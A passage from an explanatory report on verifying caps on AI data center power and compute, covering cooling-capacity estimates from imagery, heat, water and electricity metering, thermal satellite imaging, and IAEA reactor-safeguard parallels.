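Epoch AI lists each Omaha building at 79 MW of IT power, well under half of the modeled cooling capacity. With the overheads above, an estimate based on the fans alone would be between 145 and 195 MW, depending on whether chiller motors heat the tower water. Epoch AI doesn't explain the gap in its methodology or its entry for the site. Spare towers may explain some of it, and Google may also have sized the towers for Nebraska's most humid days. Either way, an analyst can estimate the towers' capacity almost exactly and still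 be off by a factor of two on IT power.

### How large are the errors?

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it had to compare its model's predictions with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of those values. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, and the largest error was bigger before the tuning, so the model will probably be less accurate at new sites. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value.

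Based on manufacturers' specifications, actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending mainly on the temperatures of the water and the outside air. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

Suppose an agreement capped each site at 100 MW of IT power, and the estimation errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A verifier that flagged every estimate above 140 MW would wrongly flag one in ten sites built exactly to the cap and catch about 60% of sites at 150 MW. Raising the threshold to 200 MW would almost eliminate false alarms, but the verifier would then catch only about 14% of the 150 MW sites. More photographs of the same building would help little, since most of the error comes from not knowing the equipment's operating conditions and very little from counting it.

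Other kinds of evidence help more. Epoch AI has six sources on power capacity at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Some are direct reports, and others are estimates from cooling equipment and chips. They put each building's facility power between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists found that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. A range that wide would be hard to use as evidence against a state that denied breaking a cap.

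The best public test is Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers there by 22 August 2025, with roughly 200 MW of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 121 chillers on 8 September with the same total capacity, or about 1.7 MW per chiller. When Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached 1 GW, the visible equipment amounted to only 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even if the true figure were twice that, the site would have had 700 MW of cooling, still too little to support his claim.

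SpaceX later gave figures for the site in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The figures add up to at least 830 MW of "compute power" by June 2026. Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers, which would put IT power at 946 MW. Its own cooling calculation gave about 850 MW, 10% less. The test was not blind, because the analysts already had the filing, but the two figures come from different kinds of evidence.

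The largest known mistake came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, but the fans there belonged to air-cooled condensers. Evaporation removes so much heat that a single tower fan in Omaha accounts for about 15 MW, nine times as much as a whole chiller at Colossus 2. The researchers noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. The figure might have seemed reasonable for a building several times larger.

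The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, so a verifier should record "no estimate" for them rather than a small load. Satellites could also miss portable coolers, which trucks could bring after one pass and remove before the next. For early 2027, Epoch AI projects about 1,390 MW of permanent cooling at Colossus 2 and thinks mobile coolers could help the site support 1.5 GW.

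### Installed capacity and actual load

A fan count measures how much heat a site could remove, which is usually more than it actually removes. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers typically average 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't tell how fast their fans are turning.

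New buildings can also stand partly idle. Epoch AI had estimated that Abilene reached 600 MW of operating capacity on 1 April 2026. A post by Oracle, OpenAI's partner there, then implied that only 200 MW was running on 22 April, and Epoch AI moved its estimated date to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

Cooling towers sometimes give off visible vapor, a sign that a building is operating. In January 2026, vapor was rising from five of the seven towers at each of two Google buildings in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* concludes that both buildings were running close to full capacity, which makes sense if the other two towers at each are spares. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* concludes from vapor in images from January 2023 and February 2024 that two buildings in Nebraska had started up.

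All of these sightings date from winter. Vapor condenses into a white plume more easily in cold, damp air, so a tower can produce a thick plume under a light load in January and may show none at full load in July. An operator can also spread the same heat over all seven towers by running each more slowly. Vapor is therefore good evidence that a building is operating, but a poor measure of its load. Thermal images, covered in the next section, can reveal warm equipment that gives off no vapor.

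If an agreement caps the size of facilities, installed cooling capacity is the right thing to measure, even when half of it is idle. If the agreement instead limits how much computing a site does, the verifier needs to know how much heat is removed hour by hour, which requires instruments on the site.

### What an inspector can check

Scher and Thiergart emphasize that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready yet. Cooling plant suits this approach because its technology is well established and inspectors can examine it without seeing any of the computing.

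An inspector could start with the chillers' nameplates. Each plate gives the model and serial number, and the manufacturer's data sheet lists that model's cooling capacity at stated temperatures, so the inspector no longer has to guess capacity from the size of the fans. A state could swap the plates, but the inspector can compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records and check whether the coils and motors match the model.

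The temperatures at which a cooler is rated matter as much as its rated capacity. A dry cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature gap between the water and the air. With its fans at the same speed, it removes about four times as much heat from 45 °C water on a 5 °C day as on a 35 °C day. An agreement that capped installed cooling would therefore have to specify the rating temperatures.

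Design documents give details that the plates don't. A piping diagram shows which units serve which hall, and an equipment schedule shows the design temperatures and the number of spares. Operators install spares so the servers can keep running when a unit breaks down or needs cleaning. If two of Omaha's seven towers are spares, the working capacity is about 150 MW instead of 210 MW. But the operator can switch on a spare tower, and it works as well as any other. The agreement could count spares toward the cap, or inspectors could seal their valves, though an operator would object to a seal that delayed repairs in an emergency. If inspectors measure the heat instead, they don't need to settle which units are spares.

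### Measuring the heat itself

The calculation needs one flow meter and two thermometers, one on the pipe that brings warm water out of the building and one on the pipe that returns it cold:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature difference

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree. For water it is about 4.19 kJ. To remove 100 MW with a temperature difference of 10 °C, the plant must therefore move

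100,000 kW / (4.19 × 10) ≈ 2,400 kg per second

or about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in 17 minutes. At 3 meters per second, a fairly brisk speed for water in a large pipe, that flow needs a pipe about a meter across, or several smaller ones. An inspector can use pipe sizes as a rough check on the whole declaration before installing any instruments.

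The thermometers need to be accurate, especially when the temperature difference is small. If each is wrong by 0.1 °C in opposite directions, the heat figure is off by 2% at a difference of 10 °C, but by almost 7% at 3 °C. Antifreeze introduces another error, because a mixture that is one-quarter propylene glycol has a specific heat about 5% lower than that of pure water. Inspectors would therefore want to sample the liquid.

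The placement of the meters determines which heat they measure. Meters on the loop that leaves the server rooms measure the heat from the IT equipment and little else. On the loop to the cooling towers, they would also measure heat from the chiller motors, and an inspector who didn't subtract it would overestimate the computing load. Meters on one loop miss heat that leaves by another, so the inspector has to trace the pipes and look for branches that bypass the sensors. Some of the servers' heat also leaves in air rather than water, even where cold plates cool the chips. Comparing the total heat with an electricity meter's reading would expose a large missing loop, because the energy that enters the building must also leave it.

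### What nuclear inspectors already do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already uses coolant measurements in this way. Research reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and can produce more of it at higher power. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon, 2016) describes two ways to cheat. A state could run a reactor above its official power rating, which many reactors' wide safety margins would allow, or run it for more hours a week than it declared.

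Running a reactor above its rated power takes more coolant flow and more capacity to remove heat. An inspector who knows the flows and the heat exchangers can judge how far the reactor could exceed its declared power. The IAEA also requires states to update their design information when they increase a reactor's heat removal capability, and it verifies the changes. A data center agreement could adopt the same rule, so that adding chillers would trigger an inspection even if the state said it had added no chips.

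The IAEA may attach thermal power monitors to larger reactors to find out how they run, and seal the monitors' cabinets against tampering. The IAEA's *Verifying the Research* (2019) describes an advanced version that uses coolant flow and heat extraction to calculate how much plutonium a reactor produces. This version works remotely, and inspectors can adjust how often they visit based on the results.

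Such instruments need maintenance. Most nuclear power plants measure water flow with venturis, narrowed sections of pipe that chemical deposits can foul, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The trade magazine's article, which favors one product, recommends correcting the readings with an ultrasonic meter. If fouling makes the flow look higher than it is, the operator overestimates the reactor's power and turns it down. At a data center, the same fault could make a compliant site appear to exceed its cap, so an agreement would need a procedure for recalibrating the meter before anyone made an accusation.

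Coverage is also a concern, because a sealed meter can help detect misuse only at the site where it is installed. Reid and colleagues report that the IAEA inspects some reactors below 25 MW less than once a year, and that in many past cases misuse came to light long after it took place.

Inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a reactor has produced from its heat output because physics largely fixes the yield for a given reactor and fuel, at roughly one gram per megawatt-day in a reactor fueled with natural uranium. A data center has no such fixed ratio between megawatts and FLOP, so inspectors can use a heat meter to verify a limit on power, but the meter alone isn't enough to verify a limit on computing.

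### Water records

Sites with cooling towers can also be identified by their water use. Evaporating a liter of water takes about 2.4 MJ, so towers that shed 100 MW entirely by evaporation use about 42 liters a second, or 950,000 gallons a day. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), which draws on actual and planned sites, reports that peak daily demand at a large data center with evaporative cooling can often exceed 1 million gallons in summer, and may reach 8 million gallons at some planned facilities. Evaporating all 8 million gallons over a day would remove heat at a rate of about 840 MW.

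The true figure would be lower, because operators regularly drain some of the water to stop minerals from building up in the towers. If a quarter of the intake were drained, 8 million gallons a day would correspond to about 630 MW. An inspector who meters both the supply and the drain can subtract one from the other instead of assuming what share is drained.

Daily water records are much more useful than annual ones because water use is highly concentrated on the hottest days. A site with a modest annual total may have a very large peak, and the peak better indicates its capacity. A utility that agrees to reserve millions of gallons a day for a new customer also learns the site's intended size before the cooling towers are built. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* mentions several technology companies that have signed such agreements with local utilities.

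Outsiders can rarely see water-use records. Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water* found that people in Nebraska had to rely on companies to disclose how much water their data centers use. The newspaper also reports that use varies from little to millions of gallons a year, depending on how the company cools its data center. Google has announced an air-cooled data center in Wilbarger County, Texas, that will use water only for needs such as its kitchens, according to ITPro's *Google talks up new Texas data center that uses minimal water*. It would use about as much water as an office, however much power its servers drew. Low water use therefore doesn't rule out a data center, though high use at a supposed warehouse would justify an inspection.

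## What can thermal imaging from space or from the air add?

Thermal imaging can add to a photograph of a site's cooling equipment by showing which of that equipment is warm. This could help a verifier tell a working data center from one that is finished but idle. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat that is hard to mask, but they offer no measurements. How well the method works depends heavily on how the heat leaves the building, because a thermal sensor detects radiation from warm surfaces and a data center sheds nearly all its heat into moving air or water.

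### What a thermal sensor records

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and emits more as it warms. Thermal infrared imaging records this radiation by day or night. A satellite views the ground through the atmosphere, so its sensor uses wavelengths that air hardly absorbs. A gas that absorbs little radiation at a given wavelength also emits little at it, so the hot air rising from a row of chillers is almost invisible to the sensor. The sensor instead records the fan guards, coils, casings and roofing that the hot air has warmed.

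A thermal camera can't see into buildings, contrary to headlines such as GB News' *Cutting-edge British satellite which can see through walls from space*. SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* corrects this, but then claims that the same satellite can detect movement indoors. The satellite could detect movement only if it changed the temperature of the outer wall or roof.

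Thermal satellites use two bands, mid-wave (wavelengths of about 3 to 5 micrometers) and long-wave (about 8 to 14). A surface at 27 °C emits roughly 13 times as much at 11 micrometers as at 4, so a long-wave sensor has far more radiation to detect. But mid-wave emission rises by a larger percentage as the surface warms. Warming by 15 °C increases emission by 77% at 4 micrometers and 23% at 11.

Shorter wavelengths also allow a smaller telescope. At 4 micrometers, a telescope 500 km up needs a mirror about 70 cm wide to separate two points 3.5 m apart. At 11 micrometers, it would need one about 1.9 m wide, which is too big for a small commercial satellite.

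Reflected sunlight is a bigger problem in the mid-wave band. When the sun is high, a surface that reflects a fifth of the sunlight at 4 micrometers can reflect about as much radiation as it emits. At 11 micrometers, the reflected part is well under 1%. Sunlight also warms dark roofs and parking lots, which affects images in any thermal band. The best time for an image is therefore the end of the night, when most of the previous day's warmth has gone.

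An analyst also needs to know the surface's emissivity, which is the radiation it emits as a fraction of the theoretical maximum at its temperature. Paint and concrete have emissivities of about 0.9 to 0.95, and bare metal may be below 0.3. Assuming 0.95 for a surface whose true value is 0.90 makes it look 3 or 4 °C too cold at a wavelength of 11 micrometers, and a little over 1 °C too cold at 4 micrometers. These figures leave out radiation reflected from the sky. Bare metal mostly reflects the cold sky, so a shiny duct full of hot air can look colder than the grass beside it.

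Clouds block both bands. Wind cools warm surfaces, and rain wets them, so two images of the same equipment under the same load can differ by several degrees. Comparing units within one image is more reliable than comparing images from different nights, since neighboring chillers have the same weather and usually the same paint.

### What happens in a large pixel

Free thermal images come mainly from two American programs, both of which use the long-wave band. Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over a site every eight days, usually in mid-morning, and their thermal pixels are 100 m wide. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has pixels of about 70 m and passes at varying hours of the day and night.

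Suppose a data center has 1,000 square meters of condensers, the outdoor coils that release its heat, and their surfaces are 15 °C warmer than their surroundings. A Landsat pixel covers 10,000 square meters, so the condensers fill a tenth of it at best. The sensor records roughly the average over the pixel:

15 °C × 1,000 / 10,000 = 1.5 °C

A pixel 3.5 m wide covers 12.25 square meters, so the same condensers fill about 80 pixels, most of which show nearly the full 15 °C.

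The table also lists 25 m pixels for Osiris, a set of long-wave satellites that the thermal imaging company Hydrosat plans to begin launching in 2027 (Hydrosat, 2026). It lists 3.5 m pixels for HotSat-2, a mid-wave satellite operated by the British company SatVu.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Largest share of one pixel that the condensers fill | Warming of that pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 10% | 1.5 °C |
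| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 20% | 3 °C |
| Osiris (planned) | 25 m | 40–100% | 6–15 °C |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 100% | 15 °C |

The range for Osiris depends on the layout. A compact block can fill a whole pixel if it lines up with the pixel grid, but a row 10 m wide fills at most 40%. In HotSat-2's images, that row would be about three pixels wide, so many of its pixels would also include some cooler ground.

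Landsat can measure a difference of 1.5 °C, but neighboring patches of asphalt, grass and bare soil often differ by more than that. In a search for an unknown site, a pixel 1.5 °C warmer than its neighbors would therefore be very weak evidence of a data center. An analyst who already knows the address can compare the same pixel before and after the data center starts up, preferably over many nights.

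The air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 have a capacity of about 1.7 MW each. If each takes up 30 square meters, which is plausible, 1,000 square meters of condensers would correspond to 33 chillers with a total capacity of about 57 MW. A 1 GW site with the same chillers would have nearly 18,000 square meters of them, enough to fill almost two Landsat pixels if they stood close together. Free Landsat images may therefore be enough to show that a giant campus has started up, but detecting this at a 50 MW site requires much smaller pixels.

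The National's *Oil pipeline damage to be tracked by heat-sensing satellites* (2026) describes SatVu's cameras as 30 times more powerful than those of Landsat and Copernicus, the European Earth observation program. For Landsat, that figure is the ratio of the pixel widths, 100 m to 3.5 m. One Landsat pixel covers the same area as about 800 SatVu pixels.

### Why a thermal image is not a power meter

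The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging of operating data centers to future research. It says heat might show at the chillers, the substations, and the walls and roofs of the data halls.

The roof looks like the obvious target because it is so large. Suppose a 10,000 square meter roof is at 30 °C and its surroundings are at 20 °C, or 303 and 293 kelvins. With an emissivity of 0.95, the extra radiation is

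0.95 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × (303^4 − 293^4) ≈ 57 W per square meter

or about 0.6 MW for the whole roof. If the building uses 100 MW, this is 0.6% of its load. The roof also warms the air that blows over it, which might carry away another megawatt or so.

Even this example overstates how much the roof would warm, because modern roofs are insulated. If the air inside is 30 °C warmer than the air outside, a well-insulated roof of this size lets through only about 75 kW, which would make its outer surface about half a degree warmer than the roof of an empty building. Operators also keep the halls at a steady temperature, so the roof would look much the same at 10 MW as at 100 MW. If a roof is clearly warm, sunlight or hot exhaust blowing across it is a more likely cause than heat passing through it.

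The condensers are better targets because the heat leaves through them. But the 1,000 square meters in the earlier example can reject 57 MW into the air while radiating only about 0.09 MW more than their surroundings. The heat carried by the air depends on its temperature and on how much air the fans move. If the fans double their airflow and the air leaves at the same temperature, the chiller rejects twice as much heat but looks the same in the image.

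Cooling towers are even harder to assess by thermal imaging, because the water vapor they give off carries away energy without having to be hot. On a dry afternoon at 40 °C, the moist air leaving a tower may be at 30 °C, so a tower at full load could look colder than the pavement around it. In winter the same tower may look warm, or its plume of droplets may hide the surfaces below.

A thermal image can still set an upper limit on the load, because a chiller that is off rejects no heat. If an image of Colossus 2 showed 40 of its 121 chillers warm and the rest at air temperature, the site could be rejecting at most about 40 × 1.7 MW = 68 MW, subject to errors in the capacity figure. But if the operator had spread the same load over all 121 chillers, every one would look slightly warm, and the limit would be the full cooling capacity of about 200 MW. Operators often have good reason to spread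 the load, since fans use less electricity at low speed.

The substation may be more informative than the chillers. A transformer loses a small part of the power passing through it as heat, which warms its oil. If the oil is 55 °C above the outside air at full load, it would be around 25 °C above at half load, by a standard engineering formula. This difference is large, and a big transformer with its radiators covers several 3.5 m pixels. However, the oil takes hours to respond to a change in load, many transformers have fans, and two transformers sharing a load each stay cooler than one carrying it alone. An analyst would need to know the transformer's model and the substation's wiring to convert the temperature to megawatts, and nobody seems to have published a test of this on a data center.

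### What SatVu has shown so far

SatVu has published the most prominent thermal satellite image of a data center, and the company has a stake in how people interpret that image. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, went into orbit in June 2023 and stopped working that December, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*. SatVu then had no satellite in service until 2026.

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with 3.5 m pixels, of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin miners run large halls of specialized computers, so their electricity use and heat resemble those of an AI data center, though the cooling equipment may differ. SatVu says the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and shows which parts of the site are active or dormant.

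Differences that sharp between neighboring units are believable, since a 3.5 m sensor should be able to show them. But SatVu gives no capture date, no estimate in megawatts and no comparison with the site's metered load. It says the image reveals "near-real-time activity", but the image was already about two years old if it came from HotSat-1, as it presumably did. Texas bitcoin miners also switch off machines when electricity is expensive, so a cold section may have been off only for the evening.

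That habit would allow a good test. The operator knows when it shut down each hall, and an analyst could try to work out the same schedule from the images alone. The test would show how often analysts misjudge a building's status from thermal images, which any verifier would need to know before making an accusation.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) offers investors proof of when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, but gives no example of this. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is impossible because clouds block the sensor. The paper says that a chiller's heat signature changes with workload, grid demand and efficiency, and that a campus that looks hotter than others may be less efficient. For a verifier, this means that a hotter chiller may be removing more heat or may just have dirty coils.

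HotSat-2 reached orbit on 30 March 2026, and SatVu reported contact with it within three hours. The first images appeared on 7 May, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). They show an oil refinery in Cuba, another at Jamnagar in India and the Gorgon gas liquefaction plant in Australia.

The Cuban image is the most persuasive. HotSat-2 photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. An image of hot equipment is good evidence that a refinery is running, and the announcement supports that reading. However, SatVu released the image ten days after the announcement, so it wasn't a public prediction.

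SatVu also says that Gorgon was running at 50% of capacity and that Jamnagar was below full capacity. It doesn't explain how it reached either conclusion, and it gives no margin of error for the 50% figure. Gorgon has three production lines, so SatVu can't have arrived at 50% just by counting the warm ones.

Refineries are also much easier targets than chillers. A surface at 227 °C, common in a refinery, emits about 120 times as much radiation at 4 micrometers as one at 27 °C, while a condenser at 42 °C emits less than twice as much. A verifier therefore can't use success with furnaces and flares to predict how well HotSat-2 would work on a row of chillers.

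SatNews (2026) gives 29 June as the start of commercial service. HotSat-2 can also record thermal video for up to 60 seconds. Averaging many frames would reduce random noise in the measured temperatures, but it would not correct an error caused by assuming the wrong emissivity. The video would also show little change in a chiller's temperature, because it changes little in a minute.

SatVu planned to launch HotSat-3 later in 2026, and by early December the only public report of a launch was an August article in The National. The newspaper wrote that HotSat-3 had gone up in April and sent its first images two months later, but it probably meant HotSat-2, because those dates conflict with SatVu's own schedule for HotSat-3.

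### The reactor at Yongbyon

Arms control analysts have used heat as a sign of activity since before AI data centers existed. The best-known case is Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium for weapons. International inspectors have had no access to the site since 2009, so outsiders depend on satellites.

GB News reports that SatVu's images of Yongbyon, taken over three months, showed heat from reactors and warmer water leaving a pumping station. The warmer water is probably the more useful observation, because a thermal camera can detect little through a reactor building's thick walls, but the cooling water carries the waste heat outside.

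The older plutonium-producing reactor there gives off about 25 MW of heat at full power, as much as a data center with 12,000 to 14,000 H100s. If all of that heat goes into one cubic meter of water per second, the water warms by

25,000 kW / (1,000 kg/s × 4.19) ≈ 6 °C

A thermal sensor with 3.5 m resolution should be able to pick out a warm stream until it mixes with the river. Once mixed into a river flowing at ten cubic meters per second, the stream warms the water by only 0.6 °C, which an analyst could easily mistake for the effect of sunlight on shallow water. Even when the stream is clearly visible, the analyst can't work out the reactor's power from the stream's temperature without also estimating its flow.

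In December 2023, the IAEA said that a newer reactor at Yongbyon was discharging warm water. It took this as a sign that North Korea was bringing the reactor into operation, but said it could not confirm this without access. The caution was sensible, because an analyst can't tell from warm water alone what heated it. At a site with two reactors, the analyst also has to know which pipe belongs to which reactor.

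The same limits would apply to a data center that discharged its heat into a river. Repeated images might show that it was running and when it stopped, but not how large its load was.

### Covering a whole country

Sharp thermal images cover little ground. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers, so imaging all of China once would take 600,000 scenes. The European Space Agency says the planned HotSat fleet will be able to measure the heat of any building on Earth several times a day. That may become true for any chosen building, but it doesn't mean the fleet could measure every building that often. SatNews reports that SatVu wants ten or more satellites within two to three years, which would allow up to 20 observations a day of important targets.

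Hydrosat's satellites cover wider areas in less detail. The two existing ones collect more than 10 million square kilometers a day, slightly more than the area of China, though spread around the world. Osiris would record strips 160 to 340 km wide. A verifier could look for warm spots in these strips and then send a sharper satellite to examine them. At a resolution of 25 m, however, a row of chillers would be one warm spot among many, including bakeries, laundries, greenhouses and district heating plants, many of which are also warm all night. The wide strips would probably be more useful for checking a list of suspicious buildings than for making one.

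Depending on one company would also be risky. When HotSat-1 failed after six months, SatVu's customers had no new images for more than two years. Other suppliers are on the way. SatNews' *Hydrosat Unveils Nyktòs Tactical MWIR Program, Expands European Footprint for Sovereign ISR* (2026) announces a mid-wave program from Hydrosat. *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space* (Kuthunur, 2026) describes a startup whose satellites are meant to spot urban heat, crop stress and wildfires. Governments presumably have better sensors, but they would be reluctant to show the images to a state they accused.

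### From aircraft and drones

An aircraft can carry the same kind of sensor much closer. A common thermal camera for drones is 640 pixels wide and has a field of view of about 45 degrees. From 100 m up, each pixel covers about 13 cm, enough to compare individual fans on one chiller. The drone can also image the coils from the side, which may be barely visible from a satellite overhead, and it can return every hour beneath clouds that would block the satellite's view.

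SynMax judged from heat measurements that the finished building at Vineland wasn't operating, which remains the closest thing to a public test from the air. Thermal images are best suited to questions like whether a site is on or off.

A rival state could refuse such flights, but there is a precedent for allowing them. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with agreed sensors, including thermal scanners with a resolution of 50 cm. Domestic law could also restrict them. In 2001, according to SlashGear, the US Supreme Court required a warrant for a thermal scan of a private home. That ruling concerned a home, but a data center's owner might still challenge the flights in court.

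At a declared site, a thermal survey could reveal cooling loops that the heat meters miss. Inspectors could fly over the site on a cold night, mark every warm unit and compare the result with the declared piping diagram. If they found a warm cooler that isn't on the diagram, they would know where to attach another meter.

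## What can electricity meters at a declared site prove?

A verifier can install its own electricity meters at a declared site, and the readings can show almost directly whether the site stayed under a power limit. They are much weaker evidence of what the chips computed, because the verifier also needs a model that links energy to operations, and the model's errors are many times larger than the meter's.

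### Where to put the meters

Cables called feeders carry power from a site's substation to each building, where distribution units pass it on to the racks. A meter measures the total power drawn downstream of it, so its position determines which loads the verifier can separate. The table gives rough counts for a site with 100,000 H100s, 32 to a rack.

| Position | What the reading covers | Meters needed |
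|---|---|---|
| Substation | Everything the site takes from the grid, including cooling and offices | A few |
| Building feeder | One building, or the cooling plant if it has its own feeder | Dozens |
| Rack | The servers and network equipment in one cabinet | About 3,100 |
| Chip | One AI chip | 100,000 |

A verifier with only a substation reading has to guess the PUE before it can estimate the number of chips. Meters on the cooling plant's feeders remove most of that uncertainty. Rack meters also distinguish AI servers from storage and ordinary computers, and show which racks are busy. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a facility's power can fall within seconds from near its maximum toward an idle level of 20–25%.

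Baker and colleagues think a few standard meters might cover a whole data center, but precise readings for each chip may require a redesigned server with a sensor between every chip and its power supply. One option they suggest between these extremes is to put meters on the distribution unit that feeds each server.

### Making the readings trustworthy

The verifier worries that the operator will tamper with a meter, and the operator worries that it will record or transmit more than the agreement allows. Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA, whose inspectors read instrument logs on site under the owner's supervision, so the instruments don't need to transmit anything. The owner could also check a random sample of the meters for hidden functions. For example, the verifier could deliver twenty meters, let the owner pick five to take apart, and install the rest.

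A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, is much easier to build than a tamper-proof one. Inspectors need to seal the current transformers and wiring as well as the meter. The current at a substation is too large to pass through a meter, so these transformers scale it down by a fixed ratio. If the meter is set for a ratio of 2,000 to 5 and the operator fits a transformer with a ratio of 3,000 to 5, the reading falls by a third without anyone touching the meter. Inspectors should also test the transformers, wiring and meter together against a reference meter from a laboratory that both sides accept.

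Inspectors can check several meters against one another. The substation reading should equal the sum of the feeder readings plus small losses, so an operator who altered one meter would have to alter others to match.

Power that reaches the servers without passing through a meter is harder to catch. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. At a 150 MW site, a heat measurement with a 2% error could be off by 3 MW. It could not confirm the electricity reading exactly, but it would expose a hidden cable carrying 10 MW.

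### Has the site stayed within its power limit?

A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 150 MW of IT power. An error of 0.5%, which is ordinary for commercial meters, would be 0.75 MW, enough to run about 500 H100s. That error could be acceptable under an agreement that capped sites at 150 MW, but not under one with MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because 500 H100s would reach that ceiling in about two months.

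A meter reading shows how much power the site used, which may be less than it could use. An operator could install twice the declared number of chips and leave half of them switched off until it decided to break the agreement. Even an honest site uses less than its capacity, by an amount that depends on the workload. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which, at peak use, training left about 3% of the power capacity spare, while inference, the use of finished models to answer requests, left about 21%. Peak readings would therefore give a good idea of the size of a training cluster but would underestimate an inference cluster. An agreement could also limit the rating of the site's transformers and breakers, which would restrict its power use however many chips it held.

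Batteries can let a site exceed a limit on power without its substation meter showing it. A site with a 100 MW cap and 200 MWh of batteries could run 150 MW of equipment for four hours while drawing no more than 100 MW through the meter. It would then have to recharge the batteries, which waste some energy, so it would do slightly less computing over the month than it could have done without them. Batteries therefore don't help an operator evade a limit on monthly energy. To enforce a limit on computing at any one moment, the verifier would have to meter the batteries as well, or put its meters between the batteries and the servers.

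### From energy to operations

Checking that a site's work was as declared takes more than an upper limit on its computing. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates the site's total computing and compares it with the amount that the declared work explains. If the two nearly match, there was no room for a large undeclared run. The verifier has to check the declarations separately, for example by rerunning random samples of the declared work. An appendix to their report describes three ways to do the accounting.

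The simplest way counts chip-hours. Meters show how long the chips were active, and the verifier calculates how much of that time the declared work would have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

In 30 days, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 40% utilization, a declared run of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP would use all of them. But if the operator reaches 50%, the run takes only 57.6 million chip-hours, and the operator can use the equivalent of 20,000 chips all month for something else.

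Baker and colleagues would therefore have the verifier assume a high utilization, close to the best achievable in practice. If the verifier assumed 50% and an honest operator reached only 40%, a fifth of the operator's chip-hours would have no explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators become more efficient, perhaps with payment for the resulting savings. It's hard to imagine the United States and China agreeing to that readily, since each would be improving the other's AI program.

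Another way estimates the operations directly from the energy:

operations = energy used by the chips × operations per joule

The verifier has to calculate this over short intervals and add up the results, because the number of operations per joule changes with the work, the temperature and the chips' clock speed. Training also repeats some calculations, because redoing them can be quicker than fetching stored results. The repeats use energy but don't count toward the size of the model's training run. An agreement could cap the ratio of operations performed to operations declared, but a strict cap would make training considerably less efficient.

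The remaining way is to check whether the chips' power draw rises and falls as expected for the declared work. This check depends on the classification methods in the next subsection.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how tightly a chip's total energy use limits the number of operations it could have performed. They measured Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100, while the chips multiplied large tables of numbers. Operations in 32-bit arithmetic used the most energy, 19.5 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), and 8-bit operations on zeros used the least, 0.79. Most of this 25-fold range came from the format of the numbers. Even when every operation used 16-bit arithmetic, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers make more of the chip's circuits switch than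 others. Baker is also the lead author of the accounting scheme, so hostility toward it can't explain these discouraging results.

An operator can exploit that range by using little energy for the declared work and putting the difference into hidden work, because the verifier has to allow for honest work that used more energy. In the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, the declared work fills 42% of the machine's 16-bit capacity. The operator could fill all the remaining time with 8-bit work, which runs twice as fast, without pushing total energy above what honest work might have used. The hidden operations would then equal 116% of the machine's full 16-bit capacity.

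A real operator might not reach that figure, because it combines the most favorable value of every quantity. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that matches the expected energy and still hides at least 41%. The bound falls to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions they considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions.

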